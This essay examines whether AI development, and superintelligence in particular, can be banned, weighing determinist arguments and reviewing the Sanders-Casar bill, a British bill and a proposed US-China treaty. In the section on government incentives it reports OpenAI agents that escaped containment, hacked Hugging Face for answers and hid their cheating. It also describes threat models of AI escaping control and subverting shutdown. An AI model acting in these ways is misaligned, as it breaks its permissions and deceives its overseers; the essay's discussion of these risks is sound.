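# Whether AI Development Can Be Prohibited: Boredom, Profit and Competition as Drivers of Technology

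## What a ban on AI could mean, and the argument that it is impossible

A ban on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that forbids building or deploying some kind of AI and has no set end date, so the word can cover quite different rules. Since 2025 several legislators, researchers and AI company employees have called for one, usually on the most powerful systems rather than on AI as a whole. A common reply is that a ban is unrealistic. People will keep developing technology because they are bored, because it pays, and because their rivals will do it if they do not.

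### The technology and the vocabulary

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are American, and DeepSeek is one of several in China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the two countries as the centres of most frontier development. According to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed in July 2026, the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research.

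Use of AI is much less concentrated than its production. By late 2024, AI was already used in medical imaging, drug discovery, university teaching and weapons development, according to the philosopher Nir Eisikovits, who argued in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024) against the idea that all of this had to happen.

Compute is the number of operations used to train or run a model. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. More compute, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets have driven recent progress, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. Proposals for a ban focus mostly on compute because it depends on physical hardware. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count more readily than ideas. Scher and colleagues at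 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times that amount and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B roughly five times, so the limit would forbid repeating training runs that companies had already completed by 2025.

Both of those are open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes in its summary of the same safety report that users can remove the safeguards of such models more easily, and that outsiders have a harder time monitoring their use. A ban on training new models would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

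Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive work, but drafters of bans define it differently. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues defines it as any AI so far above human performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would prohibit superintelligence permanently. According to Cappelletti's Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill covers systems that could destroy or disempower humanity, and also any system that exceeds human cognitive ability. Only the bill's definition would include an AI that outdid people at every kind of office and laboratory work but could not destroy humanity. In practice the treaty would probably prohibit that AI too, because nobody knows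 in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues would therefore presume that any unauthorised development beyond their limits aims at one.

A pause halts development until a set date or until stated conditions are met. Pacing limits how fast capabilities advance without halting development. The Sanders-Casar bill pairs its permanent ban with a pause, which would stop work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. *Pacing the Frontier* made a milder request, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described these as tools for use only if a slowdown becomes necessary.

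People in the industry use these terms loosely. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier development or "temporarily pause" it. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes this statement with some suspicion about the motive. Five months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for slowing down. The two statements are compatible, since one can want the option to pause without wanting to use it now, but a reader who saw only the word "pause" in each would think the company had reversed itself.

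### Which activity, for how long, and by whom

A ban on AI could cover research, building or deployment, which are different activities. Research is largely thought, conversation and publication. Building a frontier model means running a data centre for a long time. Deployment means releasing or selling the model, so a company under a deployment ban could still build one and keep it in-house. Scher and colleagues would cap training and outlaw the deployment of superintelligence. They would also restrict some research, because better algorithms let developers get more capability out of the same permitted compute.

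A ban on further AI research and development would not have to take away the AI that people already have. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued for a global halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, point out in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, that ChatGPT could stay in use under such a ban, though it would not change as often.

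Proposed bans also differ in how long they would last. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas defines technological restraint as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, "or at least" from deploying it, and he treats delay separately (Maas (2022), in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken*). Some proposals fall between indefinite restraint and delay. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call, with no end date, to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Scher and colleagues, who drafted their treaty to show what such a prohibition could look like, think it might last for decades.

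Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who run Mechanize, a company that works towards automating all jobs, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that AI will come whatever anyone decides. They accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate such a technology, but deny that humanity can forgo it. Someone who wants twenty years for safety research and someone who thinks AI is inevitable may therefore agree about what is possible, and disagree only about whether those years would be worth having.

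A third source of confusion is who stops, which could be one company, one country, or all of them. A laboratory that halts while its competitors carry on falls behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. For this reason, the proposal summarised by Fudan University would have frontier laboratories in several countries suspend work together, subject to verification that each is keeping the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might have roughly six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese halt that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. The claim that a ban would not work may therefore be true of a national ban but false of a global one. Maas lists the usual difficulties with a global ban, which governments would have to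 negotiate, monitor and enforce for a technology that moves fast and has both civil and military uses.

Whether a ban is feasible is a separate question from whether it is desirable. Amodei considers a ban neither feasible nor desirable. So do Barnett and colleagues, who expect automation to bring longer lives and great abundance and would like it sooner. Scher and colleagues consider a ban desirable and technically workable but concede that the political will is missing. One could also consider a ban highly desirable but infeasible. People easily confuse the two questions, and some have a reason to. Eisikovits observes that companies and entrepreneurs who profit from the adoption of AI have an obvious interest in the public seeing it as inevitable. That interest is a good reason to check their claims, but it does not make the claims false.

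### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the argument that a ban on AI is impossible looks like this:

1. Boredom, profit and competition are permanent.
2. Together they ensure that someone builds any capability that is possible and valuable enough.
3. Law can neither remove these motives nor outweigh them.
4. So a ban on AI fails.

"Boredom" here covers everything people do for its own sake, such as tinkering, following their curiosity or enjoying a hard problem. The argument combines several claims, and few people defend all of them. Barnett and colleagues come close, but they base their case on "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives" and say little about curiosity. Their position is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows a largely fixed course that human choices can delay but not change.

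The claim that the motives are permanent has to hold for a particular technology, so evidence against it would be a field that researchers lost interest in, a product that stopped making money, or rivals who gave up a contest and did not resume it. In the first decade of the twentieth century, electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars. Maas attributes their later decline to buyers coming to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Carmakers wanted profit throughout, but buyers' tastes determined which car would earn it.

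Any technology that people could have built and would have valued at the time, but that nobody built for a long time, would be evidence against the claim that someone always builds what is possible and valuable enough. For example, people wove for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. But if a technology counts as not valuable enough just because nobody built it, no evidence could count against the claim. A fair test requires judging how valuable a technology would have been before considering whether anyone built it.

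Barnett and colleagues propose a way to make the premise testable. They set aside technologies with good substitutes, such as nuclear power, which a country can replace with coal or gas, and look only at those that offer something unique along with quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, such as nuclear weapons. They also exclude human cloning, which they admit looks like a genuine counterexample, because its advantages would take many decades to appear. These restrictions leave few cases to test. Maas warns that the remaining record is biased, because people remember failures of arms control but largely forget abandoned projects, and later observers tend to assume that those projects would never have worked anyway. Documents from the time are better evidence than hindsight because they show what people believed they were giving up.

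A prohibition that held despite the pull of money or rivalry would be evidence against the claim about law. One unusual candidate is the mechanised sawmill, which English inventors and investors left alone for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed it. Nobody expects a statute to abolish curiosity, so showing that people will stay curious does little to support the claim. Yudkowsky and Soares grant on the If Anyone Builds It site that no law can stop scientists from thinking about better algorithms in private, but they expect research to slow down a great deal once it is illegal. Defenders of the claim need to show that enough people, with enough compute, would carry on despite the penalties, which in the Sanders-Casar bill run to as much as twenty years in prison.

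Whether a ban on AI would fail depends on what counts as failure. Most observers credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. Anyone who wanted fewer nuclear powers can call that a success. Scher and colleagues need a stricter standard for superintelligence, because they think that a single one, built by anyone, could end human life. But someone who wants time to prepare for powerful AI would be content with a ban that held for fifteen years before anyone broke it.

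### Two readings of "impossible"

On the strong reading, no ban on a sufficiently valuable technology can ever hold, however hard governments try. Barnett and colleagues make this claim, within the limits they set. The weak reading, that a ban is unlikely under present politics, has plenty of support. The Sanders-Casar bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti reported, and in the same month the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, relays the remark from Reuters). Strictly speaking, Johnson was describing a consequence of a moratorium, but a bill does not pass when the people who control the legislature consider its consequences unacceptable.

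Speakers often don't make clear which reading they intend. In an interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said of stopping or pausing the technology that "it's just not possible", citing the country's geopolitical adversaries and the amount of capital at stake. Both are facts about the world today, and only the strong reading requires them to be permanent.

The two readings depend on different evidence. A single prohibition that held for generations against a powerful and immediate incentive would refute the strong reading without affecting the weak one. A bill that dies in committee supports the weak reading but is almost no evidence about the strong one. The weak reading can also stop being true, for example after an election, a serious accident, or an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

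## The view that AI will be built whatever anyone decides

Anyone who holds the strong reading has to explain why every prohibition on a sufficiently valuable technology must eventually fail. Barnett and colleagues give the fullest explanation. They compare civilisation to a stream flowing into a valley, with physical constraints and economic incentives acting as gravity. People may put up barriers by banning some technologies and promoting others, which will slow the water but not stop it from reaching the valley floor. They conclude that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever it decides now.

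Mechanize's essay addresses a narrower question than whether AI can be banned. It argues that society cannot choose AI tools that help workers over AI agents that replace them, because somebody will build the agents anyway. According to the essay, the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. The company benefits if talented people believe this argument, and the essay closes with an advertisement for software engineers who want to help "accelerate the inevitable".

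### Why invention looks inevitable

Every invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before someone had learned to generate it. Barnett and colleagues call this structure of dependencies the tech tree, and argue that people discover it rather than design it.

People who hold this view mainly cite how often different people invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could smelt aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran his jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost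 identical telephones. The patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, argued that independent multiple discovery is "the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one" in science. In his view, discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need a special explanation. Barnett and colleagues extend the pattern to AI. They infer from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough compute to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first existed around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

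Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact with each other, and conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society will find in time. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet they had irrigated agriculture, street grids around public plazas, the concept of zero, currency, a hereditary nobility and a tax bureaucracy.

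The wheel, which they list among these shared inventions, fits the pattern badly. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply from the same month, Luke Drago points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but built no carts, although one Maya causeway ran for over sixty miles. Some historians blame the lack of suitable animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals. He adds that the Romans' recipe for concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years, and that after Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, nobody made a machine of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century.

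A determinist can reply that a cart is worth much less without an ox or a horse, and that all of these technologies exist everywhere now. This is reasonable, but it weakens the determinist's claim. If people can leave a useful invention unused for many centuries, then "soon after it becomes possible" is a tendency with large exceptions. Mexico also got the cart from the Spanish conquerors rather than developing it independently.

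### Substitutes and the pull of full automation

Barnett and colleagues argue that restrictions on technologies such as nuclear power have held because good substitutes existed. They expect restrictions to fail when a technology has no good substitute. One of their examples is the printing press, which Catholic monarchies tried to control in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Their licensing and censorship failed to curb Protestantism. This is weak evidence about bans, because those monarchies had already accepted the printing press and were trying to control what it printed.

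Whether a technology has substitutes also depends partly on policy. Fossil fuels had no good rival for a long time, and by the essay's reasoning nobody could have expected to restrain them. Governments and investors then funded wind and solar power through years when neither could compete, until their prices fell. Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to work for individual users, would like to do the same for AI. He proposes narrow systems that exceed human ability in one field, and assistants that know a particular person's work and values, as substitutes for agents that replace people altogether. He has a commercial interest in this outcome, as Mechanize does in the other.

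Barnett and colleagues would answer that any arrangement that keeps a person involved is limited by the number of people and their hours. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once. They expect machines to have the same advantage in almost every job, because a machine could in principle do any task. Drago concedes that his alternative is speculative. He also relied on the weakness of the agents available in October 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

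The substitutes argument applies better to full automation than to superintelligence. Under most of the proposed bans, people would keep the AI they already have. If existing models can do most of what businesses and hospitals want, a good substitute for superintelligence is already available, and by the essay's criterion a ban should be comparatively easy. If superintelligence would bring a large further advantage, the ban should fail by the same criterion. The argument therefore needs an estimate of how much more a superintelligence would offer its owner, after allowing for the danger to the owner.

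The essay ends by arguing that any nation that declines advanced AI "will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world". This gives each government a reason to fear refusing alone, but if all of them refused, none would fall behind.

### Two earlier versions of the argument

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) made a more careful claim, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, provided that scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. Bostrom allows that in a rerun of history the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time and place, or not at all, because the conjecture concerns only where development ends up if it continues for long enough. On this view, even a capability that nobody prioritised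 will arrive, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

That second mechanism is a serious problem for a ban on one kind of AI. If governments stopped all large training runs but chipmakers kept making cheaper chips, a run that needs thousands of specialised chips today would need fewer each year, and inspectors would have to watch more and more people. Something similar has already happened in AI. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, in February 2025 that researchers understood the basic method of training neural networks long before computing was cheap enough for it to matter. Once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, and a breakthrough is likely to follow soon.

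The conjecture applies only if development continues. A ban on AI that also limited chips and research into algorithms would halt part of the general progress that makes neglected technologies easy to develop. Bostrom also distinguishes having a capability from using it. Humanity could know how to build a superintelligence and not build one, much as a country can know how to make a weapon that it does not make. The conjecture is compatible with a ban on building superintelligence, provided that knowing how counts as having the capability.

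Bostrom gives no particular reason why somebody will always make the effort, but Dafoe does. Historians who reject determinism often say that a technology "merely opens the door", leaving people free to walk through or not. Dafoe accepts this and adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Any group can ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Over centuries, ways of living that use powerful technologies spread at the expense of those that do not, in a process that resembles natural selection and that nobody has to intend. People also anticipate the pressure and adapt before anyone attacks them, so the mechanism can operate in peacetime.

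Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years. He says the regime gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and said he would return within a year with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry. Dafoe argues that Japan could choose for itself only as long as stronger countries left it alone. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that the sea gave Japan time, and that a people on the Asian steppe would have had much less.

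In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad find a similar pressure between modern states. They argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption. They also note that states overwhelmingly rely on technology invented abroad. If that holds for frontier AI, a refusal by the few countries able to invent it would largely prevent its development, and the many countries that would otherwise import it could not easily develop it themselves.

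Dafoe's position is more moderate than that of Barnett and colleagues. He told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that the world now shares much more of a common culture, both of which weaken the selection pressure. He also thinks people can sometimes change the order in which technologies arrive; for example, someone could have invented the seatbelt before the car. But he doubts this is easy, because it requires seeing two workable paths before the market does and correctly predicting which will turn out better.

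His mechanism also depends on somebody adopting the technology while others abstain. Perry could end Japan's experiment because the United States had not joined it. If every country capable of building a technology refused to, no outsider would have it to use against them. A determinist will answer that such a refusal is fragile, since a single defector would have the advantage to itself. That may be right, but it depends on whether countries can trust and check one another. The histories of Japan and Mexico contain no evidence about this, because neither country had an agreement with the foreigners who eventually arrived.

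### What simultaneous invention leaves out

Cheap aluminium did not depend on either Hall or Héroult alone, because if one had died young, the other would have found the process that same year. Barnett and colleagues want to draw the much larger conclusion that the world would have got cheap aluminium whatever anyone decided. But nobody had told either man to stop, and a shared refusal removes most inventors at once, whereas losing one leaves all the others still trying.

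Suppose that twenty teams are working independently on the same machine and that each has a one in ten chance of succeeding each year. The chance that at least one succeeds this year is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. If one team gives up, the chance falls only to about 86%, and a historian would rightly say that no single team mattered. If a law leads eighteen of the twenty to stop, the annual chance falls to 19%, and the machine is still more likely than not to exist within four years. If the last two teams also have to work in secret with very little equipment, so that each has a one in a hundred chance, the annual chance is about 2%, and it takes about thirty-five years for the overall chance of success to reach 50%.

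All of these worlds would produce simultaneous inventions if nobody interfered, so we cannot use a list of such inventions to determine which kind of ban is achievable. The list is also selective because it contains only things that people invented.

The effect that Bostrom describes gives the determinist a good reply, because the annual chance of success would not stay at 2%. If cheaper chips and better theory doubled it every five years, the chance that someone had succeeded would reach 50% after about thirteen years instead of thirty-five. To keep the annual chance from rising, enforcers would have to keep tightening the rules or slow the progress that was making the forbidden machine easier to build. Unless the annual chance falls towards zero, somebody eventually succeeds. On these assumptions Barnett and colleagues are right that an imperfectly enforced ban only delays AI, but the length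 of the delay depends heavily on how well the ban is enforced.

Frontier AI may also be less like the telephone than the essay suggests. Bell and Gray each needed a workshop, whereas a frontier model needs a data centre and a few unusually skilled people. Drago cites a researcher who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta, and argues that companies would not bid like this if talent were interchangeable. He also notes that OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return, and that Google published the design behind current language models when keeping it secret would have been more profitable. He believes that choices like these brought advanced AI forward by decades. Nobody can check that figure, and Dafoe's point about cheap computing suggests that others would have made the same advances before very long. The shortage of talent is also easing as AI takes over more of the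 research.

### Whether "bans only delay" could be wrong

Drago complains that nothing could refute the essay, because its authors can always say that an unbuilt technology offered no decisive advantage or that not enough time has passed. They do say something like this about human cloning, where they think a single generation of restraint proves little.

The complaint is only partly fair. A slow advantage like that of cloning is easier to forgo than one that appears next year, and Barnett and colleagues are open about limiting their claim to quick ones. But they do not state a deadline. Without one, they can treat any ban still in force as a delay that has not ended yet, and any ban that has ended as confirmation of the theory. Bostrom's conjecture has the same problem. He is right that it is not a tautology, since it would be false if research continued and people still never developed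 some achievable capability. But at no point could anyone confirm that people will never develop it.

The view could be tested if it included a deadline. For example, a determinist might claim that when a technology is feasible and would give its owner a decisive advantage within ten years, someone will build it within thirty years of a ban. One well-documented exception would be strong evidence against this claim. But a determinist who accepts the deadline also concedes that a ban might hold for up to thirty years, which is longer than many advocates of a pause are asking for.

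The job advertisement at the end of the essay is a related concession. Drago asks why anyone would need to recruit for the inevitable, and compares Barnett and colleagues to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. But their position is consistent. They say that the outcome is fixed but its date can change, so they can sensibly try to bring it forward. If one company can do that by hiring a few engineers, though, governments could push the date back, probably by much more, by stopping thousands of engineers.

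### What a delay would be worth

Barnett and colleagues see delay as almost entirely harmful. They expect full automation to produce medical cures that would greatly extend the lives of billions of people now living, so people would die in every year of waiting who could have been saved. About 60 million people die each year out of a world population of about eight billion, or 0.75%. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to the deaths of 0.75% of the people alive. If the same technology might instead kill everyone, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut that risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. By the same reasoning, a twenty-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 15 points.

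Under more realistic assumptions, a smaller risk of extinction would justify a delay, since cures take time to develop and distribute and would not prevent every death. Counting future generations lowers the required risk much further, because extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a delay would do them little harm. If only people now alive count, someone who puts the danger at 1% will still think a twenty-year delay does more harm than good, but someone who puts it at 30%, and thinks two decades of research could halve it, will find the delay roughly justified even on the generous assumption about cures.

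The second person does not need a permanent ban. Critics of the essay have pointed out that the generation of restraint it dismisses for cloning would be very valuable for AI, because the result may depend on how well people understand these systems when they build them. Some also hope that humanity will learn to cooperate better and so gain a control over technology that it has lacked so far. That could easily take centuries, longer than even optimistic advocates expect a ban to hold. Safety research needs much less time, but it has to continue during the ban. If the researchers stopped work along with the developers, the world would face the same danger twenty years later and would have gone without the cures in the meantime.

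## The view that superintelligence can be banned

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence argue that no country would gain by breaking it, whereas determinists expect any ban to collapse because the first country to break it would have the advantage to itself. The supporters believe that nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than its makers, so a country that built one would get its own people killed along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to keep the ban.

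Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are the best-known defenders of this view. Others include Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who joined the argument in June 2026. They want to ban different things. Yudkowsky and Soares would halt AI research and development worldwide. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti co-wrote, proposes prohibiting superintelligence for twenty years. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) opposes systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and calls for developers to build tools that lack at least one of the three.

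### Why a government might keep a ban

Developers train an AI by adjusting its parameters until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this can produce a system whose aims look right during training but diverge from what its makers wanted once it is powerful enough to have other options. Such a system could kill people without hating them, by putting the land, energy and materials they depend on to another use. The British MP Alex Sobel told Parliament that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command", as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports.

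Supporters of a ban point to recent failures of control. Sanders cited a case in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. This is good evidence that developers cannot reliably control existing agents, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone. For that to happen, such behaviour would also have to persist in far more capable systems, without anyone learning to correct it in time.

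Leaders have a selfish reason to obey the ban even if they are unsure of the danger. Suppose a government is certain to win the race if it breaks the ban, and considers the death of its whole population nine times as bad as victory would be good. Breaking the ban is then worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. If it considers those deaths ninety-nine times as bad, the chance has to be below 1%. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the Sanders-Casar bill, reasons similarly. He said in a statement that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

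The selfish reason to keep a ban depends on everyone else keeping it too. A government that expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway cannot protect its people by abstaining, and may conclude that its best hope is to build it first and more carefully. Self-interest therefore helps sustain an existing ban but does much less to start one.

The argument for a ban also has to persuade the least worried government capable of building a superintelligence. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Donald Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and repeated his opposition to what he called a globalist scheme to control AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A leader who sees the technology as a prize would see a ban as giving something up. Supporters of a ban therefore need to change what leaders believe before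 they can rely on leaders' self-interest. This is possible, since beliefs about AI have changed quickly, but it is not guaranteed.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders first proposed a blunter measure, a moratorium on building new AI data centres, in a draft bill of March 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The draft quoted the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had backed. Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September.

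The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, included any system able to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. Leading models already match people at a broad range of tasks, so this version might have outlawed products in everyday use. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), the bill itself covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It also covers any system that could destroy or disempower humanity, whatever else the system can do.

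Stan reports that the pause accompanying the permanent ban would start at once and cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Its length would depend heavily on the administration in office, because a president could shorten it by hiring quickly and issuing lax rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

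After the pause, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before development and obtain final approval before release. The department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command, and supervise the removal of those capabilities. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

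Sanders and Casar compare the maximum prison term of 20 years to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. This would be a much stronger deterrent than a fine, because a frontier company that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars could treat almost any fine as a business cost.

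Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence elsewhere, but the pause would not depend on them.

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, said that an "existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome of the current path. Some people close to the technology therefore take the danger seriously, although employees who disagreed had less reason to issue statements.

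The bill is unlikely to pass a Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. If both houses did pass it, Trump could veto it, and they would need a two-thirds majority in each to override the veto.

### The British bill

On 8 September 2026 Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in the House of Commons to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". The Next Web's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that he used the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbencher to make a short case for a new law. Bills introduced this way rarely pass because they lack government support and parliamentary time. The government has said it does not support this one.

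ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill does not compare AI with human intelligence.

Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards such a system could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was greater. A court would have to order the model forfeited and, normally, destroyed. The government would also have a duty to seek a worldwide ban and to convene a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months.

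The draft's practical effect comes mostly from its rules on what it calls precursors. One set covers four skills that an AI might exercise without meaningful human direction: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. Deliberately making an AI materially better at any of these would count as facilitating superintelligence, and good intentions would be no defence. A security company that trained an AI to find weaknesses by breaking into systems on its own could therefore commit a serious crime, even if it wanted to help banks fix those weaknesses.

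The draft also forbids automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of AI development without people approving the aims and methods at each important stage. This would affect the industry immediately. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" (letter reproduced in part in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Whether a company broke the law would depend on how closely its staff supervised the work. The draft would forbid some of the steps that might lead to superintelligence years before anyone had to decide whether a finished system was superintelligent.

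In a written answer of 28 September, a British government minister said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That approach suits a faulty medical tool, which does no harm until a hospital uses it. It would not help against the danger Sobel describes, because a system that could escape from its developer's data centre would be dangerous before its release.

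The government has since moved closer to supporting a ban. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Supporters of a ban can argue that this principle rules out superintelligence until somebody knows how to control it, but a company can accept the principle and say it is working on control while it builds superintelligence.

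### A treaty led by the United States and China

A British or American ban would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an international agreement meant to solve this problem. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would all apply the same restrictions at home.

Members would cap training runs, restrict research on better algorithms, and forbid research that makes the agreement harder to verify, such as methods for training a powerful model on equipment that inspectors cannot easily find. Developers could still build small models. Because members would not trust one another, much of the draft is about how they would check compliance.

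Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that the agreement would be strong enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at once, but warned that better AI or new training methods could make it less effective. Every year of delay therefore weakens the agreement or forces its parties to adopt tighter limits.

### Public opinion, campaigners and money

Polls suggest that many people would support a ban, though support depends heavily on the wording. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would welcome the technology after enough testing. It is therefore stronger evidence of support for the conditional ban that Hinton and Bengio asked for than for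 the permanent one in the Sanders-Casar bill.

In Britain, YouGov asked 2,344 adults for ControlAI in January 2025 whether they would support outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans", and 60% said yes. 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them. Both surveys were commissioned by organisations that campaign for restrictions, and neither measured how many people would accept a ban that meant giving up medical advances or that China ignored. Support would probably be lower if the questions mentioned those drawbacks. Even so, majorities of this size make it hard to argue that voters would never allow a ban.

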